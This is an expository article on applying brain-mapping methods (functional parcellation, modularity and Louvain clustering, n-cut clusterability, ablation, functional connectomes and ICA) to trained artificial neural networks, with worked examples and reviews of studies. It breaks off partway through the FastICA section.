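# Functional parcellation and graph analysis of artificial neural networks

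## How brains are divided into regions, and how the method carries over to a neural network

Functional parcellation is a neuroscience method in which researchers record activity at many places in a brain and group places whose activity rises and falls together into regions. They can then treat the regions as nodes of a graph, measure the strength of the link between each pair, and study the pattern of links. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied the same method to artificial neural networks by grouping the internal parts of a trained network according to how they respond to inputs, naming the groups, and measuring the links between them.

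A large language model contains millions of artificial neurons, so a list of what each one responds to would be too long to read, and it would leave out how they work together. A test score covers the behaviour of the whole model but none of its parts. Betzel (2020), in *Community detection in network neuroscience*, describes the same gap in the study of brains. Some measures apply to single nodes and others to the whole network, and groups of nodes make up a middle scale between them. A description at that scale could be short enough to be useful if the network does fall into groups, which is an open question for each artificial network.

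### From a brain scan to a map

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood flow and oxygenation that accompany it. Each image contains one value for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. In *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) used voxels 3 millimetres on a side and took an image every 3 seconds, so a run of 6.2 minutes gave 124 values for each location. These values form the location's time series, which the rest of the method uses as its starting data. The volunteers lay still and awake with their eyes open, and had no task. The team afterwards removed the parts of the signal that tracked head movement, slow drift and the average of the whole brain.

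A parcellation divides a system's units into parcels, which are groups of units with similar response profiles. Yeo and colleagues parcellated the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. They correlated the time series of each of 18,715 cortical locations with those of 1,175 reference points spread evenly over the cortex. For each person they kept the strongest 10% of these correlations, then averaged the results over 500 people. The resulting profile for each location recorded which reference points it tended to correlate with, and a clustering algorithm grouped locations with similar profiles. Many patches at opposite ends of the brain ended up in the same group.

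The result was a coarse map of 7 groups and a finer one of 17. Neuroscientists call these groups "networks", which are different from artificial neural networks. The team chose the numbers 7 and 17 by repeatedly splitting the locations at random into halves, clustering each half separately, and looking for numbers of groups at which the results agreed. It also ran the clustering on a second set of 500 people and got consistent networks. But Yeo and colleagues say they do not know whether the cortex has a single correct number of groups.

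For finer work, many researchers use the map from *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI* (Schaefer, Kong and colleagues, 2017), which was made from the scans of 1,489 people and comes in versions of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 parcels. By comparison, anatomists estimate that the cortex has 300 to 400 classical areas, which they distinguish by cell structure, function and wiring. The procedure balances three aims: grouping locations with similar time series, placing borders where the pattern of correlations changes abruptly from one spot to the next, and keeping the locations in each parcel close to its centre. Without the third, strong long-distance correlations would scatter a single parcel over the brain.

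In both maps, the clustering algorithm only numbers the groups, and a person then labels each one with a description of what it does. Yeo and colleagues note that researchers have often labeled networks found in resting scans by their resemblance to areas that become active during some task. The grouping and the label therefore rest on different evidence, and one can be right even if the other is wrong.

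### From a map to a graph

With a map in hand, researchers average the time series of all the voxels in a parcel and compare the averages pair by pair. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For two units x and y with values over n moments,

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_{t}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars stand for averages. The value is 1 if the two always rise and fall in step, −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Differences of size drop out: a unit that swings between 0 and 100 can correlate perfectly with one that swings between 0 and 1. A map of 400 parcels has 79,800 pairs, and the correlation of each pair becomes an edge weight, the number attached to the link between two nodes of the graph.

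A graph of this kind records functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between the activity of two units or parcels. Structural connectivity is the strength of the physical link between them. Researchers estimate it in a living human brain from diffusion MRI, which tracks water moving along bundles of nerve fibres. In an artificial network, they can compute it from the weights, the numbers set during training, without running any input. The two kinds of graph can give different groups. Betzel reports that structural modules in brains tend to be compact patches, while functional modules tend to be spread over several distant places, and that the two do not match exactly.

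Functional connectivity does not show that one region influences another. Correlation is symmetric, so it does not indicate direction. Two regions can also correlate because both connect to a third, or because a third drives both. *The causal interaction in human basal ganglia* gives these as reasons to go beyond pairwise correlation, and adds that complex systems generally have many more indirect connections than direct ones. Correlations can also change when a person goes from resting to doing arithmetic, even though the brain's wiring stays the same, according to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*.

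Correlation can still provide some evidence about causes. Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) argue in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* that it narrows the set of likely causal explanations. Choosing among those that remain usually requires interfering with the system. Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues (2022) recall in *Causal mapping of human brain function* that early maps of human brain function came from such interference. Doctors saw what patients lost after damage to a particular spot, or what happened when they stimulated it. Imaging gave far wider coverage but moved the field away from this kind of causal inference.

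### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

A module is a set of units that someone claims work together. In graph analysis, it is more narrowly a community of nodes with denser links to each other than to nodes outside it. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman proposes finding communities by looking for a division with fewer links between groups than chance would produce, or equivalently, more links within them. Minimizing the number of links between groups isn't enough, because putting every node in one group leaves no links between groups.

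Modularity, written Q, is the score built on this idea. In the version for weighted links that Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, use, it is

$$Q = \sum_{c}\;\sum_{i,j\,\in\,c}\left(\frac{A_{ij}}{2m}-\frac{k_i}{2m}\cdot\frac{k_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here A_ij is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, k_i is the total weight of all edges at node i, and m is the total weight of all edges in the graph. The outer sum goes through the modules c and the inner one through the pairs of nodes inside each, so that links between modules add nothing. (It meets every pair twice, as i, j and as j, i, hence the 2m.) The product of the two fractions is the share of the weight that would fall between i and j if each node kept its total and the links were otherwise placed at random. It serves as a null model, a picture of what one would see if there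 were nothing to find. Added up module by module, the formula becomes easier to use by hand:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{w_c}{m}-\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

with w_c the weight of the edges inside module c and K_c the sum of k_i over its nodes. The first part is the share of edge weight inside the module and the second is the share expected by chance. A graph left in one piece scores exactly 0. A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, since graphs with purely random links can reach one too.

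Finding the division with the highest Q is too slow for any large graph, so researchers settle for a good one. The most popular shortcut takes its name from Louvain-la-Neuve, the Belgian university town where Blondel and colleagues developed it. It has three steps:

1. Give every node a module of its own. Take the nodes one by one, work out how Q would change if the node joined the module of each of its neighbours, and make the move that raises Q most. Leave the node where it is if no move raises Q. Go round again until no single move helps.
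2. Shrink each module to one node. The edge between two new nodes gets the summed weight of all the edges between the old modules, and the edges inside a module become a loop from the new node to itself.
3. Return to step 1 with the smaller graph, and stop when Q no longer rises.

The user does not choose the number of modules. On a standard test case, the friendships among 34 members of a karate club, the first round gave six modules and the second merged them into four, after which nothing changed. Blondel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on six months of calls among 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company. In 35 of the 36 modules with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of members spoke the same language, although the algorithm used only the call data. Outside evidence for a set of modules is rarely stronger than this, and it was available here because the company had recorded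 each customer's language.

The division into modules depends on the order in which step 1 takes the nodes. In early tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order made little difference to Q, but Betzel warns that repeated runs generally give different divisions with almost the same Q. A common remedy is to run the algorithm many times, count how often each pair of nodes lands in the same module, and cluster the nodes using those counts.

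### An example with four units

Take four units, each with a response to the same four inputs:

- A = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- B = (2, 0, 2, 1)
- C = (0, 1, 0, 1)
- D = (1, 3, 0, 2)

A averages 0.5 and B averages 1.25. Subtract these averages, multiply the differences input by input, and the products sum to 1.5. The denominator of the Pearson formula is √1 × √2.75, or about 1.66, so the correlation of A and B is about 0.90. The six pairs give this matrix:

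| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.94 |
| C | −1.00 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| D | −0.89 | −0.94 | 0.89 | 1 |

A and B respond to the first and third inputs, C and D mostly to the second and fourth. (Four inputs are far too few for real work, where strong correlations would turn up by luck.)

The modularity formula above assumes that edge weights are not negative, so negative edges have to be handled first. Suppose the researcher drops them, leaving A–B at 0.90 and C–D at 0.89, with a total weight m of about 1.80. The Louvain algorithm starts with each unit in its own module, where Q is −0.25. Joining A to B raises Q to 0.13, and joining C to D raises it to 0.50. Merging the two pairs would lower Q to 0, so the algorithm stops with the modules {A, B} and {C, D}. All the edge weight lies inside these modules, compared with half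 expected by chance, which gives a Q of 0.50, the highest possible for two modules.

Now suppose the researcher replaces negative edge weights with their absolute values, so that −0.94 becomes 0.94. All six pairs then have a strong edge, and the total weight rises to about 5.54. The same two modules now hold 32% of the weight, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and Q falls to −0.18. No other division gets above 0 either, so the best result is a single module containing everything.

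Both treatments can be defended. Because C is 1 − A, anyone who knows the value of A also knows the value of C, so a researcher looking for units that carry the same information has reason to keep them together. A researcher looking for units that are active on the same inputs would separate them. Schwarz, Gozzi and Bifone, in *Community structure and modularity in networks of correlated brain activity*, took absolute values for their graph of the rat brain and then kept the strongest 2% of the edges. Other researchers drop negative edges or use a version of Q adapted to signed ones. Earlier processing also matters, because subtracting the average of the whole brain, as Yeo and colleagues did, makes some correlations negative.

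How different are two groupings of the same units? The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which works by counting pairs. Let N be the number of possible pairs, p the number that the first grouping puts together, q the number that the second puts together, and a the number that both put together. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{a-pq/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)-pq/N}$$

The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no better than chance, and it can go below 0. It corrects for chance because any fine-grained grouping puts most pairs of units in different groups, so a raw count of agreements would be high for almost any two such groupings.

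For four units, N is 6. If one grouping is {A, B}, {C, D} and the other keeps A and B together but leaves C and D each alone, then p is 2, q is 1, a is 1, and the index is 0.57. If the second grouping is instead the single module that the absolute values gave, then p is 2, q is 6, a is 2, and the index is exactly 0. The two ways of handling minus signs therefore produced groupings of the same data that agree no better than chance.

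### The same steps in an artificial network

The same arithmetic works on data that don't come from a brain or a time series. Schwarz and colleagues gave rats an antidepressant and calculated correlations across animals, so two spots in the brain had a strong edge between them if the rats with a large response at one also had an unusually large (or small) response at the other. In an artificial network, inputs take the place of moments or animals. If we run the network on 10,000 inputs and record each unit's response to each one, every unit has a row of 10,000 numbers to correlate with the others.

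A study may group neurons, attention heads, blocks of weights or other units, and its results hold for the kind of unit it chose. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds them up, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer works on the output of the one before. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers then revise these lists in turn, partly through neurons and partly through attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. A neuron in a language model has one activation per token, so a few pages of text already give more values per neuron than the 124 in a brain scan.

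Recording activity is far easier in an artificial network than in a brain. *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization* points out that in many neuroscience experiments, researchers can observe only some of the interacting elements and often cannot intervene. With an artificial network whose weights are available, they can record every unit without having to correct for head movement, and the same input gives the same activations each time, apart from rounding. The choice of inputs still affects the correlations, as a volunteer's state of mind does in a scanner. If half the texts are computer code and half are recipes, units that respond to code will correlate with one another, and so will units that respond to recipes. A clear split into two modules may then reflect the choice of texts as much as the model.

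The warning that correlation does not establish influence applies even more strongly to artificial networks. Two neurons in the same layer of a simple network are not connected, but they normally share inputs from the previous layer. Their activity can therefore correlate at 0.9 even though their structural connectivity is zero. Between neurons in neighbouring layers, the structural connection is a single weight that can be looked up. For neurons further apart, researchers have to combine many weights along many paths, and the result is an approximation because of the nonlinear activation functions in between.

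Interfering with a neural network is much easier than interfering with a brain. Ablation, or lesioning, means switching off or replacing the activity of chosen units to see what the network can no longer do. A researcher sets the activations of a module to zero, or to their average over many inputs, runs the tests again, and then restores the module. Neurologists rely on damage from strokes and injuries, which seldom matches the borders of a region and cannot be undone. However, some units' activations are rarely zero, so setting them to zero can give later layers input unlike anything they received in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. A fair test therefore also ablates randomly chosen sets of units of the same size. Researchers also need a comparison when they use a localizer, which picks out units that respond more to one set of inputs than to another.

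Another problem is that many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Suppose one neuron is active on dates, Korean text and the closing brackets of computer code. Its correlations with other neurons then blend three patterns, weighted by how often dates, Korean and brackets occur in the chosen texts. Modularity maximization makes this worse because it puts each node in exactly one module. The neuron will be grouped by its most common use, and the map will not show the other two. Some methods allow overlap. Independent component analysis, for example, splits the recorded activity into patterns, and a single neuron can contribute to several of them.

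Another way out is to change the unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, where "activation" now means the whole list of numbers at some point in the model. If x is that list, the autoencoder learns a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and approximates

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

with b a fixed offset. Training pushes the approximation to be close while keeping nearly all the coefficients f_i(x) at zero for any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its coefficient serves as its activation. The hope is that a direction will stand for one thing where a neuron stands for three, so that the imaginary neuron above would split into a date feature, a Korean feature and a bracket feature.

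Features are easier to label than neurons, and clustering them avoids part of the blending. But modules of features depend on how the autoencoder was fitted as well as on the clustering. The autoencoder only approximates the network's activations, so the modules leave out whatever it misses. A second autoencoder with a different size or random start may learn a different dictionary. And because each feature is zero on most tokens, the correlation between two features can depend on the few tokens where both are active.

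Finally, an artificial network has no cortical surface. Schaefer and colleagues could look for spatially connected parcels because the cortex is a sheet on which neighbours tend to have related functions. In a language model, the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them and their weights to match does not change what the model computes. A parcel may therefore consist of neurons scattered across one layer or many, and only layer depth gives a neuron anything like a location.

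This removes a constraint on brain parcels, along with a way of checking them. Schaefer and colleagues could compare their borders with those anatomists had drawn from stained tissue. Schwarz and colleagues found three communities in their rats and trusted two of them, partly because they were symmetrical between left and right although nothing in the graph required it. The third was less tightly connected and consisted mostly of voxels at the brain's edge, in fluid-filled spaces, in white matter and in the cerebellum. The algorithm must assign every connected node to a community, and this one looked like a collection of nodes that didn't fit elsewhere. A language model has no left and right sides or stained tissue to help identify such a community, so the checks have to come from fresh inputs, ablation, and null models such as the same network before training.

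## Clustering the graphs of small trained networks

Early work on clustering trained neural networks used small ones, mostly image classifiers with a few hundred neurons. A common task was sorting images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into ten classes. Small networks train quickly, so researchers can train many copies with different settings and see which results recur.

Researchers can draw two graphs of the same network. The weight graph represents structural connectivity. Its edges are the absolute values of the weights between neighbouring layers, and its modules are sets of neurons that mostly connect to each other. The activity graph represents functional connectivity. It has an edge between every pair of neurons, even within a layer, and its modules are sets of neurons that respond to the same inputs.

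### Neurons with similar connections

Layered networks are a problem for the usual methods of finding communities, which look for densely linked groups, because two neurons in the same layer have no weight between them even if they do the same job. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) therefore grouped neurons by the similarity of their connections to the layers before and after. They treated a connection as present if its weight exceeded a threshold, then fitted a statistical model in which each community has its own probabilities of connecting to each neuron in the adjacent layers. Each neuron was put in the community that best explained its connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which studies networks trained by reinforcement learning, uses one of the usual methods, the Louvain algorithm, as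 its baseline. It reports that the algorithm has limitations on neural networks because they differ from the networks it usually handles.

Watanabe and colleagues tested whether their method could find modules they had planted. They generated data from three separate networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, merged the data, and trained one network with 45 inputs and 45 outputs on the result. The method recovered the three parts. When they added links between the source networks, the method still separated the neurons almost correctly with seven links, but not with eight or more. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the test with two hidden layers and described each community by its relation to the inputs and outputs.

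A planted test shows that a method can find modules that exist, but not that ordinary training produces any. Watanabe and colleagues used a real task, based on statistics for 1,905 Japanese municipalities. Their map linked a group of outputs including births, deaths, marriages and unemployment to a group of inputs including households and people moving away. The link is plausible, but many of these figures are counts that grow with the size of a town, so many other groupings would have looked plausible too. The team acknowledges that the interpretation of such a map depends on the analyst, and that there was still no statistical test for it.

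They also tested whether networks with clearer modules perform better. Since neurons in the same layer have no direct edges between them, they computed modularity Q on a modified graph, where the weight of the edge between two neurons is the number of neurons they both connect to. They trained 300 networks on the planted data for each of several settings. In most settings, networks with higher Q made smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. The correlation weakened when the inputs to the three parts became strongly dependent on each other, and it was only −0.03 on the municipal data.

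### How separable the weights are

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its fuller successor, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* by Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), ask how well the weight graph divides into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Filan and colleagues score a division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

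Here W(X_i, X̄_i) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster i, and vol(X_i) is the total edge weight at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the cluster. A low n-cut means that the clusters are well separated. Dividing n-cut by the number of clusters, k, turns it into a probability. If we pick a cluster at random, and then pick one of the edges at its neurons with probability proportional to weight, n-cut/k is the probability that the edge leaves the cluster.

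Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow, so the team used spectral clustering:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A, and put each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) that belong to its k smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one number, and neurons with strong links between them tend to get similar numbers.
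3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as the coordinates of a point, and group nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

Unlike Louvain, this method requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, and the main experiments used 12. Because the method always returns clusters, the team also needed a null model. They randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 50 times for each trained network. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

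Filan and colleagues trained each type of network five times, with and without dropout and pruning. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Pruning deletes weights, here until 90% were gone. The team included pruning because pressure to have few connections may be what makes biological networks modular. They also tried L1 and L2 regularization, which penalize large weights. The table gives average n-cuts for three kinds of network: a plain network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons; a small convolutional network, which slides filters over the image; and VGG, a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In convolutional networks, the unit is a channel, meaning all the copies of one filter.

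| Network and task | Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | no extras | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | dropout, pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | L2, pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | L1, pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | dropout, pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
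| VGG, CIFAR-10 | pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Plain networks trained without L1 or L2 always had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions, but most convolutional networks did not. The six large pretrained image classifiers had lower n-cuts than nearly all of their 100 shuffles, though sometimes only slightly, as with ResNet-50 (4.13 against 4.19). The very low n-cuts of some shuffled networks may come from small groups of neurons that are almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues saw such groups in some networks trained with L2, and retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

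Using 12 clusters rather than another number made little difference, as long as there were several. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, almost all of the pruned plain networks beat all 320 shuffles, but with 2 clusters, none of the 40 did.

Before training, the plain networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, which means that an edge chosen as above leaves its cluster about 86% of the time. After training with dropout and pruning, it leaves 70% of the time, compared with 77% in the shuffled versions. If the 12 clusters had equal total weight, the trained networks' n-cut of 8.35 would correspond to a Q of about 0.22, compared with about 0.15 for the shuffled networks and a maximum of 0.92. Training clearly leaves structure in the weights, but most of the weight still crosses between clusters, so these networks are far from being sets of separate parts.

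Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters form because different parts of the network do different things. In one test, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. The n-cut of these networks was further below that of their shuffled versions (8.46 against 9.18) than it was for networks that only had to name the class of two matching digits (8.92 against 9.04), which fits the idea. A second test, which mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines for the network to count, gave evidence against it. If separate regions had handled the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either set alone, but it fell between the two.

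Clusters can appear in a network's weights even when the task has no meaningful sub-tasks to divide up. Ten networks trained without dropout on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels all memorized the labels, and all were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, about the same as for a network that recognizes digits. Networks given too many noise images to memorize were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, so the clusters accompany learning of some kind.

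### Why dropout raises modularity

Both groups that measured the effect of dropout were surprised that it did not make clusters harder to find. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* notes that dropout encourages neurons to spread their weight over many inputs, which should have this effect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) made the same prediction for clusters based on activity in *Clustering units in neural networks*.

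Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using 30 different settings for dropout and L1 and L2 regularization. They kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy, scored the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Dropout raised Q more than anything else they tried, especially when they measured similarity by how neurons respond to inputs. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another. This makes sense, since a network with redundant neurons is less affected when dropout removes some at random.

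Lange and colleagues say that this has little to do with what people normally mean by a module, and suggest that it may also explain dropout's effect on weights. A high Q can thus come from a network that does the same job several times, as well as from one that divides its work among specialized parts.

### What happens when a cluster is removed

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ablated clusters to test whether they have specific functions. Their paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses both kinds of graph. Edges in the activity graph are squared Spearman correlations, which compare the rank order of activations and so also capture nonlinear relationships. The team split each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest networks, and divided each cluster by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

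They call a cluster important if the network loses a lot of accuracy without it. They ranked each cluster among its random sets and combined the ranks into one score for the whole network, which would average 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random sets. The plain MNIST network scored 2.13 with weight-based clusters and 1.46 with activity-based ones. VGG-16, which classifies photographs, scored 2.54 and 1.89. Both kinds of graph therefore yield a larger number of highly important clusters than chance would.

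A few clusters mattered a great deal, but many mattered less than random sets of neurons, so an above-chance combined score does not mean that the typical cluster is important. In the MNIST network, removing a weight-based cluster did roughly a quarter more damage on average than removing a random set of neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random set, even though the combined score there was also above chance, at 1.50.

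Hod and colleagues also looked for coherence, meaning that the neurons in a cluster respond to some common feature. Removing a cluster that specialized in recognizing sevens would hurt performance on sevens far more than on other digits, so the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit class would be large. In every combination of network and clustering method, the average gap was smaller for the clusters than for random sets of neurons, so whatever the clusters specialize in, it generally isn't one of the classes.

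A different test of coherence gave a positive result. The team used an optimizer to generate images that excite a whole cluster as strongly as possible. In the CIFAR-10 network, such images excited activity-based clusters about twice as strongly as random sets. This is partly circular, because the method had grouped those neurons for responding to the same images. The result for weight-based clusters in VGG-16 is better evidence because the clustering used no images, but the advantage over random sets was only about 9% to 16%. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and it does not identify what any group does.

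### The functional connectome of a small network

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain, and a functional connectome is one built from correlated activity. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) apply the idea to artificial neural networks in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, first released in December 2024. They hold out part of the data during training, then feed it to the trained network. Each hidden neuron's outputs over these inputs form a vector. The weight of the edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between their vectors.

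Researchers often simplify such a graph by deleting all edges below some threshold, but the result depends on the threshold. Songdechakraiwut and Wu avoid choosing one by using every threshold in turn, a technique called persistent graph homology. They start at zero, where every pair of neurons has an edge, and raise the threshold to remove edges from weakest to strongest. Each removal either splits a connected piece of the graph in two or breaks a loop and leaves the piece connected. The method records the edge weights in two sorted lists, one for splits and one for broken loops. A graph of M neurons has M − 1 splits, and all other edges break loops.

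For example, with absolute values, the edges between the four units from the previous section are A–C at 1.00, B–D at 0.94, A–B and B–C at 0.90, and A–D and C–D at 0.89.

- Just above 0.89, A–D and C–D disappear. Two loops break, but all four units are still connected.
- Just above 0.90, A–B and B–C disappear. The last loop breaks and the graph splits into {A, C} and {B, D}.
- Just above 0.94, B and D separate.
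- At 1.00, A and C separate.

The list of splits is 0.90, 0.94, 1.00 and the list of broken loops is 0.89, 0.89, 0.90. To compare two networks of the same size, the method subtracts their sorted lists value by value, squares the differences and adds them up. The sum is a version of the Wasserstein distance, and computing it takes about a second for graphs with millions of edges.

The lists do not identify individual neurons, so they can be used to compare separately trained networks, where neuron 5 of one has nothing to do with neuron 5 of another. For the same reason, the method does not find modules. Three strong edges give the same lists whether they link four neurons in a chain or join three of them to a central one. Songdechakraiwut and Wu group whole connectomes rather than the neurons within one.

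In their first study, they trained 80 networks on each of three image sets: 20 with dropout, 20 with L2, 20 with batch normalization (which rescales activations during training) and 20 with none of these. They then clustered each set's 80 connectomes without telling the algorithm how each network was trained. They measured success by purity, the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their cluster. With four clusters, purity was 0.78 on MNIST, 0.87 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. Older topological methods did better on MNIST (up to 0.85) and CIFAR-10 (up to 0.98). Comparing the correlation matrices directly, neuron by neuron, gave only 0.32 to 0.51. Average accuracy did not depend on the training method, so the connectomes captured a difference that test scores would not show.

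The second study made a separate connectome for each class of images, for example by showing a network only 7s. Each training method gave 200 connectomes, from 20 networks and ten classes, and the algorithm sorted them into ten clusters. Purity was 0.46 to 0.57 with the new method and reached 0.64 with an older one. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compare this with 0.1 for random clusters, but that baseline is too low. Purity is calculated from the most common class in each cluster, whichever class that is, so random clusters of 20 would score a little over 0.2, still well below the study's results. Songdechakraiwut and Wu conclude that networks process each class through a distinct functional mechanism, but the images themselves are another possible source of the pattern. Handwritten 1s vary less than handwritten 8s, and this alone could change the correlations between neurons, even in an untrained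 network.

### Whether weight-based and activity-based modules agree

Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks in which they could set the structural modularity themselves. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, each network consists of two halves of 100 neurons with dense connections inside each half and a chosen fraction p of the possible connections between them. For this design,

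$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 when the halves are fully connected to 0.5 when they are separate. Each half sees its own digit. The network must name one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. The halves only need to tell each other whether their digit is odd or even, so each could specialize in its own.

The team measured specialization in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer to see which digit each half could report, identified which half contained the weights most useful for recognizing each digit, and checked how much each half's activity depended on each digit. All three measures rose with Q, but mostly at high values. By the first and third measures, specialization appeared only above a Q of 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves were present. By the second, it became substantial at around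 0.4. Networks with a Q of 0.35, which most people would call strongly modular, showed little or no specialization.

The clusters that Filan and colleagues found are far less separate than this. The two designs differ too much for the threshold to apply exactly, but the comparison suggests that weight clusters in ordinary networks are poor evidence of separate functions. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a reason. Signals travel along paths of many connections, so modules in the weights become modules in function only if these paths also stay within a module. Even a few links between modules let information cross in a small number of steps.

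Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the importance scores of weight-based and activity-based clusters. The two methods could still put different neurons together, because the scores only show that each grouping beats random sets.

Lange and colleagues did compare memberships, although not for the weight graph. They defined eight measures of similarity between neurons, in two families. Upstream measures are based on whether two neurons respond alike to inputs, and include the absolute correlation that Songdechakraiwut and Wu use. Downstream measures are based on whether two neurons have similar or interacting effects on the output. Measures in the same family usually produced similar groupings, but the two families agreed little with each other. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Neurons that respond alike to inputs therefore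 do not reliably have similar effects on the output, and an activity graph shows only which neurons respond alike.

More recent work has mostly tried to produce modules during training. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates both functional and structural Q for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other. This compares how modular the two graphs are, but two graphs can have the same Q and different modules. Testing whether the modules match would require the adjusted Rand index between the functional and structural groupings of the same network, with untrained networks for comparison.

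*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) says that forcing the weights into clusters reduces accuracy and leaves the modules without meaningful roles. Filan and colleagues had reported only a small loss of accuracy when they rewarded clusterability in a small network, though with pruning, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The 2026 paper instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. It reports modules whose activity follows the image classes, with accuracy close to normal.

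*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) identifies modules by their effects on the output, without clustering either graph. It silences one weight at a time in networks trained on several tasks with sparse connections, and collects the weights that matter for each task. When only one task's weights were left active, a network kept much of its accuracy on that task and did worse on the others. The same pattern appeared in separately trained networks. Clear functional modules can evidently form under these conditions.

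## Independent component analysis of language-model neurons

Unlike most of the clustering methods described so far, independent component analysis (ICA) lets a neuron belong to several groups. It treats each recorded signal as a mixture of hidden sources and estimates those sources. Neuroscientists use it to find networks in fMRI scans, and since 2025 a group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has applied it to language models.

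### How ICA separates mixed signals

Imagine two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, in proportions that depend on where it stands. ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In symbols,

$$X = AS$$

Each row of X is a recorded signal, each row of S is a source, and the mixing matrix A gives the amount of each source in each signal. The analyst knows only X, and many combinations of A and S would produce it. ICA chooses among them by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

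FastICA, the most common algorithm, works in three steps:

1. Subtract each signal's average.
2. Whiten the signals, which means replacing them with combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The analyst usually keeps only the K combinations that account for the most variance, and K becomes the number of components.
3. Rotate the whitened data until each component's distribution is as far as possible from a bell curve, or Gaussian.

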